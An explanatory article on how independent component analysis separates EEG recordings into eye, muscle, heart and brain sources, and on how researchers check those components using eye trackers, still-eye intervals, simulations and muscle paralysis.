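# Checking independent components of EEG against known eye, muscle, heart and brain sources

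## How ICA separates an EEG recording, and what it means to check a component

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hans Berger introduced its use in humans in the 1920s, and it can track brain activity from one millisecond to the next. The electrodes also pick up electrical signals from blinks, jaw clenching and heartbeats, which can be many times stronger than those from the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain). Researchers call these unwanted signals artifacts.

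Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that separates such a mixture into independent components, using only the recording and no information about the head. Each component has a time course and a fixed scalp map, which gives the component's weight at each electrode. Researchers then interpret the components as real sources, such as blinks, a neck muscle or a patch of visual cortex. They delete the components they take for artifacts and study the ones they take for brain activity.

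The mathematics doesn't guarantee that reading. ICA returns components from any recording, and researchers have to test whether a given component is a blink, most of a blink, or a blink mixed with some cortical activity. Researchers who extract features from the internal activations of neural networks, for instance with sparse autoencoders, now face the same problem.

### Why every electrode records a mixture

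Scalp electrodes detect postsynaptic potentials, mostly those of pyramidal cells. These potentials are voltage changes that arise where a neuron receives input, and they are slower than the impulses that single neurons fire, which the electrodes do not directly detect. *Computational Models in Electroencephalography* explains that pyramidal cells generally stand perpendicular to the cortical surface, so the fields of many neighbours add up.

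The summed field then crosses brain tissue, fluid, skull and skin. Current spreads on the way, a process called volume conduction, and it does so without measurable delay, according to *Characterizing and Modulating Brain Circuitry through Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Combined with Electroencephalography*. One active patch of cortex therefore changes the voltage over much of the head at once. Each electrode also responds to sources all over the brain, not only to the cortex beneath it, as Makeig (2018) emphasizes in the lecture slides *Independent Component Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*.

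Artifacts reach the electrodes by the same route. The eyeball has a standing voltage between its front and back, so the voltage across the scalp shifts when the eye turns or the eyelid touches the cornea. The scalp muscles, jaw muscles and heart add their own currents. Each channel is also a voltage difference between two sites, so any signal at a shared reference electrode appears in every channel.

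### The mixing model

Let s be the list of source strengths at one instant and x the list of voltages at the electrodes. The model behind ICA is

x = As

where A is a table of weights, the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the scalp map of one source, and each row lists how much of every source one electrode receives. The entries depend on where the sources and electrodes sit and on how well brain, fluid, skull and scalp conduct, as Vigário (1997), in *Extraction of ocular artefacts from EEG using independent component analysis*, pointed out. Nobody knows them for a real head. ICA estimates an unmixing matrix W from the data and computes

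ŝ = Wx

where the hat marks an estimate. If W is the inverse of A, the estimate is exact.

A case with two electrodes shows the arithmetic. At some instant a blink has a strength of 100 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). An alpha wave, a brain rhythm of about ten cycles per second, has a strength of 10 µV. The blink reaches a frontal electrode in full and an occipital electrode, at the back of the head, at one tenth. The alpha wave reaches the occipital electrode in full and the frontal one at one fifth. So A = [[1, 0.2], [0.1, 1]], and the electrodes record:

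- frontal: 1 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 102 µV
- occipital: 0.1 × 100 + 1 × 10 = 20 µV

Half of the occipital voltage is blink, although that electrode sits as far from the eyes as the scalp allows. To undo the mixing, invert A. Its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, which gives W = (1/0.98) × [[1, −0.2], [−0.1, 1]], and therefore:

- blink: (102 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.98 = 100 µV
- alpha wave: (20 − 0.1 × 102) / 0.98 = 10 µV

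Cleaning the recording means setting the blink to zero and mixing the components again, which is equivalent to subtracting the blink times its scalp map. This removes 100 µV from the frontal electrode and 10 µV from the occipital one. The remaining 2 µV and 10 µV are the alpha wave alone, as each electrode would have recorded it without the blink.

### Finding the unmixing matrix

The example started from a known A, but ICA has to find W from x alone. It does so by assuming that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. The electrode signals are not independent. A large frontal voltage predicts a raised occipital one, because both contain the blink. ICA therefore searches for a W whose outputs are independent.

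Many algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means transforming them so that all channels are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives the formula x̃ = ED^(−1/2)Eᵀx, in which E holds the eigenvectors of the channels' covariance matrix and D its eigenvalues. The formula rotates the data onto uncorrelated axes, rescales each axis to a variance of 1, and rotates the data back. The algorithm then only has to find a rotation, which reduces the number of unknowns for n electrodes from n² to n(n − 1)/2. With two electrodes, that means finding one angle instead of four numbers, and with sixty-four, 2,016 unknowns instead of 4,096.

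Whitening alone cannot separate the sources, because white data stay white under any rotation. Two signals are uncorrelated when no straight-line relation links them, which is a much weaker condition than independence. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, a pair (y₁, y₂) takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The correlation is zero, but if y₁ is 1, y₂ must be 0. The squares also show this dependence, since the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, while independence would require ½ × ½ = ¼.

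Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, only removes correlation. Many sets of components are uncorrelated, and PCA chooses the one whose scalp maps are at right angles to each other. The maps of real sources need not be at right angles. The two maps in the example, (1, 0.1) and (0.2, 1), have an inner product of 0.3, and a right angle requires 0, so PCA cannot return them both.

ICA chooses the rotation that makes its outputs least Gaussian. A sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals in it, so the least Gaussian outputs are the best candidates for single sources. Vigário illustrated this with three artificial signals, which were spikes like an epileptic discharge, white noise and a sine wave. He measured their kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian signal and positive for a spiky one. The spikes had a kurtosis of about 5.6. After mixing and whitening,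 no output exceeded 1.7, but after ICA one output reached 5.5. ICA works with at most one Gaussian source because two of them, once whitened, form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle, so no rotation is better than another.

Infomax, the algorithm in most of the early EEG work, takes a different path to the same place. Bell and Sejnowski, in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, pass each output through a squashing function that confines it between 0 and 1, and adjust W to make the joint entropy of the results as large as possible. Entropy here measures how evenly the values fill the available range. For two squashed outputs,

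H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one output reveals about the other. It is zero only when the two are independent. Raising the joint entropy tends to drive I down, provided that the first two terms do not pull the other way, and choosing a squashing function to suit the sources prevents that. The choice can be rough. Hyvärinen and Oja note that it is enough to know whether each source is spikier or flatter than a Gaussian, but that a wrong guess on this point gives completely wrong results. Infomax is still the default in EEGLAB, a common software toolbox for EEG, as *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection* (2025) mentions.

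### What the method assumes and what it cannot determine

Five assumptions carry the argument from x = As to a usable component.

- Mixing is linear and instantaneous. Volume conduction fits this well.
- Each source keeps one fixed scalp map throughout the recording. Activity that travels across the cortex breaks this rule, and so does an electrode that slips.
- The time courses are independent. Mains hum and cortex have nothing to do with each other, but people tend to blink just after a stimulus, when the brain is also responding to it.
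- At most one source is Gaussian.
- There are no more sources than channels.

Makeig's slides list most of these conditions, with question marks beside fixed locations, independence and the number of sources. When the conditions don't hold, ICA may split one source across several components or combine several sources in one component.

Even when ICA's assumptions all hold, it cannot determine the order, sign or scale of the components. Halving the blink's time course to 50 µV and doubling its scalp map to (2, 0.2) leaves the voltages at the electrodes unchanged, as does flipping both signs. Only the product of time course and map has a definite size in microvolts. A comparison with an outside measurement therefore has to use the shape of the time course, or the voltage that the component contributes at a given electrode. Because the components have no natural order or labels, a person or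 a rule has to decide which one is the blink.

### How ICA reached EEG

Bell and Sejnowski tested Infomax on five recorded voices, which they mixed by computer into what they called an incomprehensible babble. On average, 95% of each recovered output belonged to a single recording. A first application to scalp EEG followed almost immediately, in a 1995 conference abstract by Bartlett, Makeig and colleagues, *Independent Component Analysis of EEG Data*. Makeig, Jung and colleagues published a full paper, *Independent Component Analysis of Electroencephalographic Data*, in 1996.

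In the 1996 recordings, volunteers closed their eyes and listened for faint changes in noise. The team had chosen a small, warm, dim room to make them drowsy. The recordings had fourteen channels, thirteen on the scalp and one for the eyes. One of the fourteen components contained most of a slow rhythm near 7 Hz that dominated many channels, and another contained bursts of alpha waves that were hard to see in the raw traces. A third followed slow eye movements. Two more had a broad high-frequency spectrum, so the team inferred that they probably came from scalp muscles.

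Makeig and colleagues ran one numerical test, training ICA twice on the same data from different random starting points and applying both solutions to a fresh segment. Of the fourteen matched pairs of outputs, eleven correlated above 0.95 and none below 0.894. This is good evidence that the algorithm reaches a stable answer but no evidence that the answer is right, since a stable procedure can merge the same two sources every time. The team recognized this limitation, calling it questionable that the number of sources should equal the number of electrodes and naming the physiological meaning of the components as one of the foremost problems in interpreting them.

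In 2000, Jung, Makeig and colleagues turned ICA into a general cleaning procedure in *Removing electroencephalographic artifacts by blind source separation*. They computed the components, set the artifactual ones to zero, and projected the rest back to the electrodes. They compared this procedure with PCA and with regression, the older practice of subtracting a scaled copy of a channel near the eyes. In a five-second example, regression removed an eye movement at a frontal electrode along with some of the surrounding brain rhythm, while ICA left the rhythm in place. Deleting three components that the team took for muscle activity also revealed brain activity at the temples that muscle had hidden.

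Most of this evidence consists of traces that look better afterwards. Mains hum is an exception. Jung and colleagues knew its frequency in advance, so they could measure how much of it each component held: 75.1% for one independent component, against 57.4% for the best principal component. For eye and muscle activity, they had only their own reading of the traces. Vigário also relied on appearance. In one record, the eye channel missed a series of deflections that showed at an electrode on the side of the head, and he identified them as blinks by how long they lasted, which was very likely correct.

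Almost a decade after Jung and colleagues, the review *Electromyogenic artifacts and electroencephalographic inferences* still reported that most published techniques for correcting muscle artifacts had undergone "only modest validation attempts".

### Undercorrection and overcorrection

Subtracting a component can leave artifact in the data (undercorrection) or remove brain signal along with the artifact (overcorrection). Both result from small errors in W, and the two-electrode example shows how small those errors can be.

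Suppose ICA underestimates how much of the blink reaches the back of the head, giving it a weight of 0.05 when the true value is 0.1. Removing the blink component then leaves about 3 µV at the frontal electrode and 15 µV at the occipital one, when the correct values are 2 and 10 µV. A third of the remaining occipital signal is still blink. Now suppose ICA gets the blink's map right but misses the alpha wave's spread to the forehead, giving it a weight of 0 instead of 0.2. The blink component is then 102 µV at the frontal electrode, and removing it leaves 0 µV there and 9.8 µV at the occipital electrode, so the frontal alpha wave is lost. Regression on the frontal channel would do exactly the same damage, because the signal it subtracts also contains brain activity.

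No one could spot the second error by eye, because a blink of 102 µV looks like a blink of 100 µV, and overcorrection leaves a clean trace just as successful correction does. The first error is almost as hard to see, because 15 µV is an ordinary size for an alpha wave. An analyst who deletes more components will usually leave less artifact behind but risk losing more brain signal, so a check that measures only one of the two errors can make a bad procedure look good.

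### Four kinds of check

To do better than inspection, researchers need evidence about the source that does not come from the component itself.

Researchers can also record the source with another instrument. An eye tracker follows the gaze, an electrocardiogram records the heartbeat, and in some patients surgeons have placed electrodes inside the brain. If the component contains the source, its time course should rise and fall with the second recording. A match is stronger evidence when the second instrument doesn't pick up other sources. Electrodes beside the eyes also pick up brain activity, as Jung and colleagues stressed in their case against regression, whereas a camera does not. Even a close match shows only that the component contains the source, and the component may contain other sources too.

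Researchers can manipulate the source. Volunteers can move their eyes on cue or tense their jaws, and a few have let researchers paralyse their muscles. The experimenter then knows when the source is on and when it is off. In *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, Plöchl, Ossandón and König (2012) combined manipulation with a second recording by tracking people's gaze and recording 64 channels of EEG during guided eye movements. Manipulating one source can also change others. A person who clenches their jaw on instruction is also preparing and controlling a movement, so brain activity changes along with muscle activity.

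A third approach is to test whether the scalp map is physically plausible, usually by measuring how well a single point source of current inside the head could have produced it. This needs no extra equipment. A plausible map is useful evidence because ICA uses no information about the anatomy of the head, so the algorithm did not impose that plausibility. But it does not identify the source, because two neighbouring patches of cortex that always act together can produce a plausible map as easily as a single patch can.

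Finally, researchers can run ICA on data whose sources are already known. In *Independent Component Analysis of Simulated ERP Data*, Makeig, Jung and colleagues (2000) took six three-second recordings from the exposed cortex of a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery. They used a mathematical model of the head to project these recordings onto six simulated electrodes, then ran Infomax on the result. Every recovered time course had a correlation above 0.87 with its original. The average was 0.93, compared with 0.76 for PCA. Only this kind of check lets an analyst measure undercorrection and overcorrection directly, because the clean signal is known.

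The first simulation had limited realism because it met Infomax's assumptions of linear mixing, fixed maps and exactly as many sources as electrodes. Makeig and colleagues made the test harder by adding six weak sources, and the strong ones still came out in separate components. When they used sources with partly correlated activity, some components summed several sources, but adding stretches of data without a response allowed the algorithm to separate them again. No simulation can determine how often a living brain presents the easy case or the hard one, and the team conceded that the method's success on real recordings is difficult to verify without prior knowledge of the true sources.

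## Eye components checked against an eye tracker

Eye components are the easiest to check against an outside measurement. A video eye tracker films the pupil, often several hundred times a second, and calculates where the person is looking. It shows when the eyes jump to a new point, when the lids close, and when neither happens.

Researchers can therefore look for undercorrection while the eyes move and overcorrection while they are still. In these tests, ICA removes the signals from the turning eyeball and sliding eyelid almost completely, but it is much less effective at removing a short burst from the eye muscles.

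### Three electrical sources in and around the eye

The cornea, at the front of the eye, is electrically positive relative to the retina at the back. Dimigen (2020), in *Optimizing the ICA-based removal of ocular EEG artifacts from free viewing experiments*, puts the difference at one to several millivolts, depending on the light. This corneo-retinal dipole turns with the eye. When the gaze jumps to the right, the voltage rises on the right side of the forehead and falls on the left, and the shift lasts until the eyes move again. The shift grows by roughly 9.5 to 16 µV per degree, so a ten-degree jump can produce a signal as large as a blink.

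The name may be a little too narrow. Plöchl and colleagues cite evidence that turning the eye still shifts the voltage after the retina is surgically removed, so other voltages, such as one across the cornea, probably contribute. For ICA, the origin matters less than the scalp map. Plöchl and colleagues compared saccades (fast jumps of the gaze) of about 11.5 and 23 degrees in the same direction. The larger saccades roughly doubled the voltage but left the pattern across the scalp unchanged, which is consistent with ICA's assumption that each source has a fixed map. Saccades in other directions have different maps, but a weighted sum of a horizontal map and a vertical map can approximate them all.

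The eyelid produces its signal by a different mechanism. As it slides over the positive cornea, it electrically connects the cornea to the skin of the forehead. Plöchl and colleagues review the evidence from manipulating the lid directly. Holding the lid in place greatly reduces or abolishes the signal. Moving it passively over a healthy eye produces a blink-like voltage change, but moving it over a non-metallic artificial eye produces none. The signal therefore depends on both a moving lid and a charged eyeball beneath it.

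The eyelids also move during saccades. After an upward saccade, the lid keeps sliding for another 30 to 300 ms, which adds about 20 µV at the front of the head, compared with about 100 µV for a blink. Plöchl and colleagues found no difference between the scalp maps of blinks and this late sliding, but both differed from the map of eyeball rotation. A method that treats all eye activity as one source with one map will therefore make errors.

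The last source, the saccadic spike potential, is a sharp wave that begins 5 to 10 ms before the eyes move, peaks as they start, and is over within about 20 ms. Most researchers now attribute it to the muscles that turn the eye, whose fibres fire almost together at the start of a saccade. Dimigen's review gives several reasons:

- The spike persists in patients who have lost an eyeball but kept the muscles around it.
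- It is weak or absent in patients whose eye muscles are paralysed.
- Electrodes in the eye muscles pick it up, while electrodes inside the brain record it weakly or not at all.
- It occurs in darkness, so it is not a response to a new image.

Some researchers have argued that the cortex contributes to the spike. Dimigen finds little persuasive evidence for this, but accepts that relevant cortical activity may occur in the same few milliseconds.

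The spike is smaller than the other two signals but can do more harm to a study of brain rhythms. Even people trying to look steadily at one point make one or two involuntary saccades per second. These microsaccades, of less than one degree, hardly turn the corneo-retinal dipole, yet each comes with a spike potential. The spike contains a broad range of frequencies and looks like a burst of gamma activity, the fast brain activity above about 30 Hz. In the recordings of Plöchl and colleagues, microsaccades became rarer just after an image appeared, then more frequent, peaking at 370 ms. Because their timing is linked to the stimulus, averaging over trials doesn't remove the artifact.

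### Identifying eye components by their variance

Plöchl and colleagues recorded 14 people. Before the main task, each person made deliberate blinks and eye movements, on average 169 blinks and 873 saccades, to provide plenty of eye activity for training ICA. In the main task, the person looked at a cross in one of nine positions while a pattern of contracting rings appeared at another. On half of the trials, the cross then vanished and the person looked to the rings. On the other half, the rings jumped to the cross and the person kept their eyes still. The same image therefore reached the centre of gaze with and without an eye movement.

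ICA returned 64 components per person, or 896 in total. To decide which of them came from the eyes, the team used the tracker to divide each trial into saccades and fixations, the pauses between saccades. They then computed a ratio for each component:

r = (variance during saccades) / (variance during fixations)

and removed every component with r above 1.1. The saccade window opened 5 ms before the eyes moved, so that it included the spike potential, and closed 10 ms after they stopped.

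The ratio distinguishes the sources because they are active at different times. An eye component varies most while the eyes are moving. A component from the visual cortex varies most during fixations, when the brain responds to what has just come into view. Heartbeats and most neck-muscle activity are unrelated to saccades, so their ratios should be close to 1, and the 10% margin prevents them from crossing the threshold by chance. The measured ratios ranged from 0.04 to almost 64.

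Two experienced researchers judged the same components. They picked out 36 and 41 eye components from the scalp maps alone, and 52 and 53 when they also saw the time courses from three example trials. In a last round, the team showed them every saccade trial for any component with a ratio above 1 that they had not yet marked. Both experts ended up with the same 67, so they had marked only a little over half as many from the scalp maps alone.

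The variance rule found 64 of the 67. It also flagged seven components that the experts rejected, six of them from one participant with noisy data. These counts add up to 71 flagged components, but the paper elsewhere gives the number as 74. The area under the curve was above 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen eye component has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen component of another kind more than 99% of the time.

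These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because the test was partly circular. In the last round, the experts re-examined only components with a ratio above 1. If both had missed an eye component with a lower ratio, it kept its non-eye label and the rule was scored as correct. The team had also chosen the threshold of 1.1 after inspecting components from the same recordings, so it is unsurprising that the best threshold was 1.11. Dimigen's later work on other recordings gives better support for the value.

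Even perfect agreement between the rule and the experts wouldn't show that the components are pure, because both would accept an eye component with some frontal brain activity mixed in. To find out what else a component contains, one has to subtract it from the EEG and examine the result.

### What subtraction removed

Plöchl and colleagues averaged the cleaned data over many saccades, because averaging reveals remnants too small to notice in a single trace. They found no remaining signal from eyeball rotation or eyelids. Regression on the eye channels did worse because it has to use one set of weights for both sources, although the eyeball signal spreads further towards the back of the head than the blink signal does. So at the rear electrodes, regression removed too much during blinks and too little during saccades.

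ICA, however, fully removed the spike potential only before upward saccades. It cut the spike by about 75% in the averaged voltage and by about 85% in gamma power. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, the 85% cut in power corresponds to a cut of about 60% in amplitude, less than the 75% cut in voltage. For microsaccades, about a third of the spike remained.

Dimigen notes that most published EEG studies of free viewing show similar remnants, which are easy to overlook. Many studies align their averages to the end of the saccade, which smears out a spike at its start because saccades vary in length. Many also focus on the back of the head, where eye artifacts are smaller, and leave out the electrodes on the face, where the artifacts are clearest.

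### Why the spike potential is hard to separate

The spike's brevity and weakness make it harder for ICA to separate, although a short, sharp burst is far from Gaussian and should in principle suit the method. ICA fits one unmixing matrix to the whole recording, so a source that is rarely active has little influence on the fit. In Dimigen's picture-viewing task, saccades lasted about 44 ms and fixations about 264 ms. A 20 ms spike therefore occupied about 6% of the recording, and it was much smaller than the eyeball signal that followed. When people hold their gaze steady and make only about one microsaccade per second, the spike's share drops to about 2%.

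The spike also has no fixed scalp map. It is largest near the right eye when the gaze jumps right and near the left eye when it jumps left, and the pattern shifts within the spike's 20 ms. Several muscles pull on each eye, and they fire at nearly the same moment, so they are not independent sources either. Plöchl and colleagues suggest that ICA may treat different groups of muscle fibres as different sources, each too weak to get its own component.

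As an invented example of such a source, suppose that a rightward saccade produces a spike of 20 µV beside the right eye and 10 µV beside the left, and that a leftward saccade produces the reverse. A single component with equal weights at both electrodes can at best subtract 15 µV from each. After a rightward saccade, 5 µV remains on the right and −5 µV on the left. After a leftward saccade the signs are reversed, so the residuals cancel in an average over both directions. Dimigen notes that pooling saccades in different directions also hides residual eyeball artifacts after correction.

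In *Dissociating neuronal gamma-band activity from cranial and ocular muscle activity in EEG*, Hipp and Siegel (2013) could not identify an independent component that unequivocally represented the spike in six of 24 people. The participants kept their eyes on a cross while two bars moved towards each other, met and separated. Hipp and Siegel had discarded trials with larger eye movements before running ICA, so the only spikes left in the data came from microsaccades, which occurred 1.18 times per second.

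The same recordings show how much the spike can distort the gamma response. After the team had removed the activity of face and neck muscles, the response over the visual cortex appeared as two bursts more than half a second apart, because microsaccades were more frequent at some times than at others. Once the team removed their spikes as well, the response was sustained and matched the team's estimate of activity in the visual cortex itself.

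Hipp and Siegel removed the spikes in two ways and compared the results near the eyes, where the artifact is strongest. Before cleaning, the microsaccade rate accounted for 28% of the variation in gamma power there over the course of a trial. Subtracting components reduced this to 4%, which was still statistically detectable. Cutting out the 150 ms on either side of each spike reduced it to practically zero. Both methods recovered the response over the visual cortex, but cutting removed more of the artifact and also discarded data. The team used no eye tracker in this analysis and detected microsaccades from the electrodes below the eyes, so the comparison may leave out the smallest spikes.

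### Checking for lost brain signal

Undercorrection is fairly easy to measure with an eye tracker, because the tracker records when the eyes move. Measuring overcorrection requires knowing what the EEG would have looked like without eye activity. For this, Plöchl and colleagues used the trials on which people kept their gaze on the cross. If the removed components contained only eye activity, subtracting them should not have changed the EEG on those trials.

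It did make a difference, from 198 ms after the rings moved until the end of the trial. Microsaccades became frequent again at about the time this difference began, so the team repeated the comparison using only trials in which the tracker had detected none. The difference became smaller and was significant only at 278 ms. The remaining difference had a scalp map like that of the spike potential, and the team concluded that it came mainly from microsaccades the tracker had missed.

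The delay and the shrinkage are good evidence that microsaccades caused much of the difference. The resemblance between the maps is not. Subtracting a component removes its time course multiplied by its scalp map, so the difference between raw and cleaned data always has the maps of the removed components:

x(raw) − x(cleaned) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …

where each a is the map of a removed component and each s its time course. If some brain activity had found its way into the time course of a spike component, its removal would also have left a difference with the map of a spike.

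The team had better evidence that much of the brain signal survived. In the raw data, eye artifacts blurred the visual cortex's response to the rings. After cleaning, a sustained gamma response stood out between about 50 and 80 Hz, the range earlier studies had reported from magnetic recordings in people and electrode recordings in animals. This result rules out a total loss of visual activity but not a partial one, and it is weak evidence about the frontal cortex, which lies closest to the eyes.

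### Still eyes as a ground truth

Dimigen made the still-eye comparison a systematic measurement. He used recordings of people moving their eyes freely, which is a harder test than single saccades on cue. Twelve people searched photographs for a small grey disc, and twelve others read short stories. An eye tracker recorded both eyes 500 times a second. The readers wore 63 electrodes and the searchers 45, so Dimigen reduced the reading data to 45 to make them comparable. Four electrodes sat around the eyes.

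When a new picture or sentence appears, people briefly stop making saccades. Dimigen selected the trials on which the tracker found no blink, saccade, microsaccade or marked drift from 100 ms before the new image until 200 ms after it. This left an average of 38 trials per person in the search task and 101 in the reading task. In these intervals, the averaged gaze position moved by less than 0.05 degrees, while the brain responded strongly to the new image. A perfect correction would leave such an interval unchanged, so Dimigen measured overcorrection as the size of any change across all electrodes.

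He then varied four settings. The first two were a high-pass filter, which removes slow drifts, and a low-pass filter, which removes fast activity. He applied both to the data on which ICA was trained. The third was overweighting. He took the data from 20 ms before to 10 ms after the start of every saccade and appended these snippets repeatedly until the training data had doubled in length. This raised their share of the training data from roughly a tenth to more than half. The fourth setting was the threshold for the variance ratio.

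| Setting | Values tried | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 20, from no extra filter to 30 Hz | 2 to 2.5 Hz for pictures, 3 to 4 Hz for reading |
| Low-pass filter | 40 or 100 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Overweighting of spikes | with or without | with |
| Variance-ratio threshold | 10, from 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.1 |

All combinations together gave 800 cleaned versions of each person's recording. The filters affected only the training. Dimigen always applied the resulting unmixing matrix to the original recording, so the versions differ only in how well ICA had learned to separate the sources. (The frequencies in the table are those at which the filter starts to weaken the signal. The more common way of stating a filter, by the point at which it halves the signal, would turn 2 to 2.5 Hz into 1 to 1.5 Hz.)

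The high-pass filter made the largest difference. Before correction, rightward saccades produced shifts of up to 70 µV in either direction. ICA reduced these shifts at every setting, but left a clear remnant when the filter cutoff was below 1.5 Hz. This is probably because ICA concentrates on the signals with the most power. In free viewing, the shifts from successive saccades add up to large, slow swings, especially in reading, where most saccades go the same way. Very strong filtering was also harmful: with cutoffs above about 5 Hz the remnant tended to reverse sign, and beyond about 7.5 Hz both kinds of error grew markedly.

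All three training settings affected how well ICA removed the spike potential. With a high-pass filter at 2 Hz, frequencies up to 100 Hz left in the data, and overweighting, ICA removed the spike almost entirely in both tasks, along with the false gamma activity the spike causes. More typical training, with a 1 to 40 Hz band and no overweighting, left visible remnants. Low-pass filters at around 40 Hz are common because they suppress noise and muscle activity, but they also remove much of the spike, which leaves ICA with too little of its signal to learn from.

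Overweighting did not increase the number of components that the variance rule removed, which suggests that the spike components themselves improved. It repeated snippets that were already in the training data, so it did not make the spike's scalp map more stable. Since ICA still learned to remove almost all of the spike, the spike's small share of the data was probably a bigger obstacle than its changing map.

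Every version distorted the EEG in the still-eye intervals, most strongly at the front of the head. The distortion fell as the high-pass cutoff rose, stayed low between about 2 and 5 Hz, and then increased again. As in the work of Plöchl and colleagues, the maps of the distortion resembled those of eye artifacts, so ICA may simply have removed the effects of tiny eye movements that the tracker had missed.

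Dimigen's answer compares the versions with each other, so it doesn't depend on the maps. The versions that removed eye artifacts best altered the still-eye intervals least, and those that left the most artifact behind distorted them most. If missed eye movements explained the change, the pattern should have been the reverse. Poor training had evidently mixed brain activity or noise into the eye components. This argument is convincing for the poorly trained versions. The best versions still made small changes, and for those the comparison can't distinguish lost brain signal from noise or a trace of real artifact.

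The result also casts some doubt on Plöchl and colleagues' earlier conclusion. They describe no high-pass filter in their training data beyond the recording's own 0.016 Hz, and Dimigen found strong distortion at that setting. The problem may have been milder in their data, because their cued saccades would have caused less drift than reading does. Even so, part of the difference they attributed to missed microsaccades could have been brain signal.

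With 800 versions, one could look good by chance, so Dimigen repeated the analysis with twelve new people reading and nine new people searching pictures. The best settings were largely the same. He also compared ICA with a method that estimates each person's eye artifacts from separate calibration movements and protects a standard set of brain maps. The two methods removed the eyeball signal about equally well. In the picture task, the calibrated method distorted the intervals when the eyes were still slightly less, by 0.21 µV, but it left about a third of the spike potential.

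### Where the eye-tracker check runs out

The still-eye intervals also provided an independent test of the variance rule. With well-trained components, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.1 caused no significant extra distortion. Distortion rose at 1.0 in the picture task and at 0.9 in the reading task, presumably because the rule had begun to remove brain components. At 1.1, the rule removed an average of 5.3 components per person in the picture task and 4.0 in the reading task. This test supports the threshold more firmly than agreement with experts does, because it relies on measured distortion of the data rather than anyone's labels.

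The rule can still miss an eye source that is inactive during saccades. In a 2024 note on his code page, *Create optimized ICA training (OPTICAT) data for ocular correction of EEG* (Dimigen, 2020), Dimigen says the rule may fail to flag blinks in experiments with only horizontal saccades. A blink component gains some variance in the saccade window when vertical saccades move the lids, but may gain none from horizontal saccades. He recommends adding an automatic labelling tool that recognizes blinks reliably, although it is not always good at recognizing spike potentials.

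The still-eye test has a similar gap, because it covers a fifth of a second after a new image appears and by design excludes every moment when the eyes move. Brain activity that accompanies saccades, such as planning the movement or suppressing vision during it, rises and falls with the eye signals, so it is the activity ICA is most likely to merge with them. Data recorded while the eyes are still can't show whether this activity has been lost. Plöchl and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could flag a brain source active mainly during saccades, though they saw no sign of one in their data.

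Another approach is to have people move their eyes on purpose and see whether a known brain signal remains after the cleaning. Petrin, Brigadoi and colleagues (2025), in *An Electroencephalographic Investigation of the Impact of Eye Movements*, did this with 36 people, who had to remember two, three or five coloured squares on one side of a screen. While people hold such items in memory, a slow voltage difference develops between the two halves of the brain, and it grows with the number of items. Participants looked at the centre for half of the experiment and towards the squares for the other half. ICA preserved the memory signal about as well as the stricter practice of discarding trials with eye movements.

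Petrin and colleagues had no eye tracker, however, and judged eye movements from electrodes beside the eyes. They also filtered out everything above 30 Hz, which removed much of the spike potential, so their result applies mainly to the eyeball and eyelid signals. The memory signal ended earlier when the squares were on the screen for 500 ms rather than 100 ms, probably because both halves of the brain represented the squares once people were looking straight at them. Removing eye components can't undo such an effect, because the eye movement has changed the brain activity itself.

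## Muscle components checked by paralysis and deliberate tensing

No single instrument records all the muscles of the head and neck as a camera records eye movements, so researchers have mostly checked muscle components by changing the muscle activity itself. Six volunteers at Flinders University in Australia let colleagues paralyse them while they were awake, and participants in other studies tensed or moved their muscles on instruction. In these tests ICA removes a large part of the muscle activity, but much remains above about 40 Hz and near the edge of the scalp.

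### Why muscle is harder than blinks

The electrical activity of muscle, called the electromyogram (EMG), comes from motor units, which are groups of muscle fibres each controlled by one nerve cell. Sustained tension in the forehead, temples and neck can involve dozens of motor units firing independently, and ICA can't return more components than there are channels. Tou, He and colleagues (2026) give this in *ICA-S^3^M* as one reason why ICA separates such activity poorly. Their other reason is that the pattern across the scalp shifts as people tense different muscles, whereas ICA gives each source one fixed map. Muscle activity then spreads over many components that also contain brain activity, an effect they call smearing, which combines splitting and merging.

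A frequency filter can't separate muscle activity from brain activity because their frequencies overlap. According to the review *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* (MEG is the magnetic counterpart of EEG), contracting muscle produces signals from about 20 to 300 Hz, with most of the power towards the lower end. This range covers gamma activity and part of the beta band (13 to 30 Hz). The forehead muscle peaks at 30 to 40 Hz, the main chewing muscle at 50 to 60 Hz and the neck muscles at around 100 Hz. *Electromyogenic artifacts and electroencephalographic inferences* reported that even weak muscle activity is detectable across the scalp down to the alpha band.

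Muscle activity can reach the EEG even when people aren't clenching their teeth, because keeping the head up and the mouth closed takes constant, gentle tension. In *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG* (2014), Yilmaz and colleagues put a needle electrode into the left temple muscle of relaxed people, recorded a single motor unit, and averaged the EEG around the moments when it fired. Even this one unit produced a spike in the averaged EEG, usually smaller at more distant channels.

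Muscle tension also varies with what people are doing. In *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008), high-frequency power on the scalp rose when 98 people performed mental tasks. The rise didn't depend on how hard the task was, but power was higher in tasks that involved moving a limb or the eyes. In four other people, whose muscles the team had paralysed, gamma power did not change significantly during the tasks. Four people are too few to exclude a small change in the brain's gamma power. Still, an experimenter who sees gamma power rise during a task should suspect muscle first. The link with the task also weakens ICA's assumption that sources are independent, because muscle and brain activity then rise and fall together.

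### Recording awake people without muscle activity

Whitham, Pope and colleagues (2007), in *Scalp electrical recording during paralysis*, recorded EEG from two people performing mental tasks before and during a complete neuromuscular blockade, which stops nerves from activating muscles. The blockade spared only the dominant arm. Above 20 Hz, EEG power was 10 to 200 times higher before the blockade than during it. If the brain's contribution stayed the same, at least 90% of the power in that range before the blockade came from muscle.

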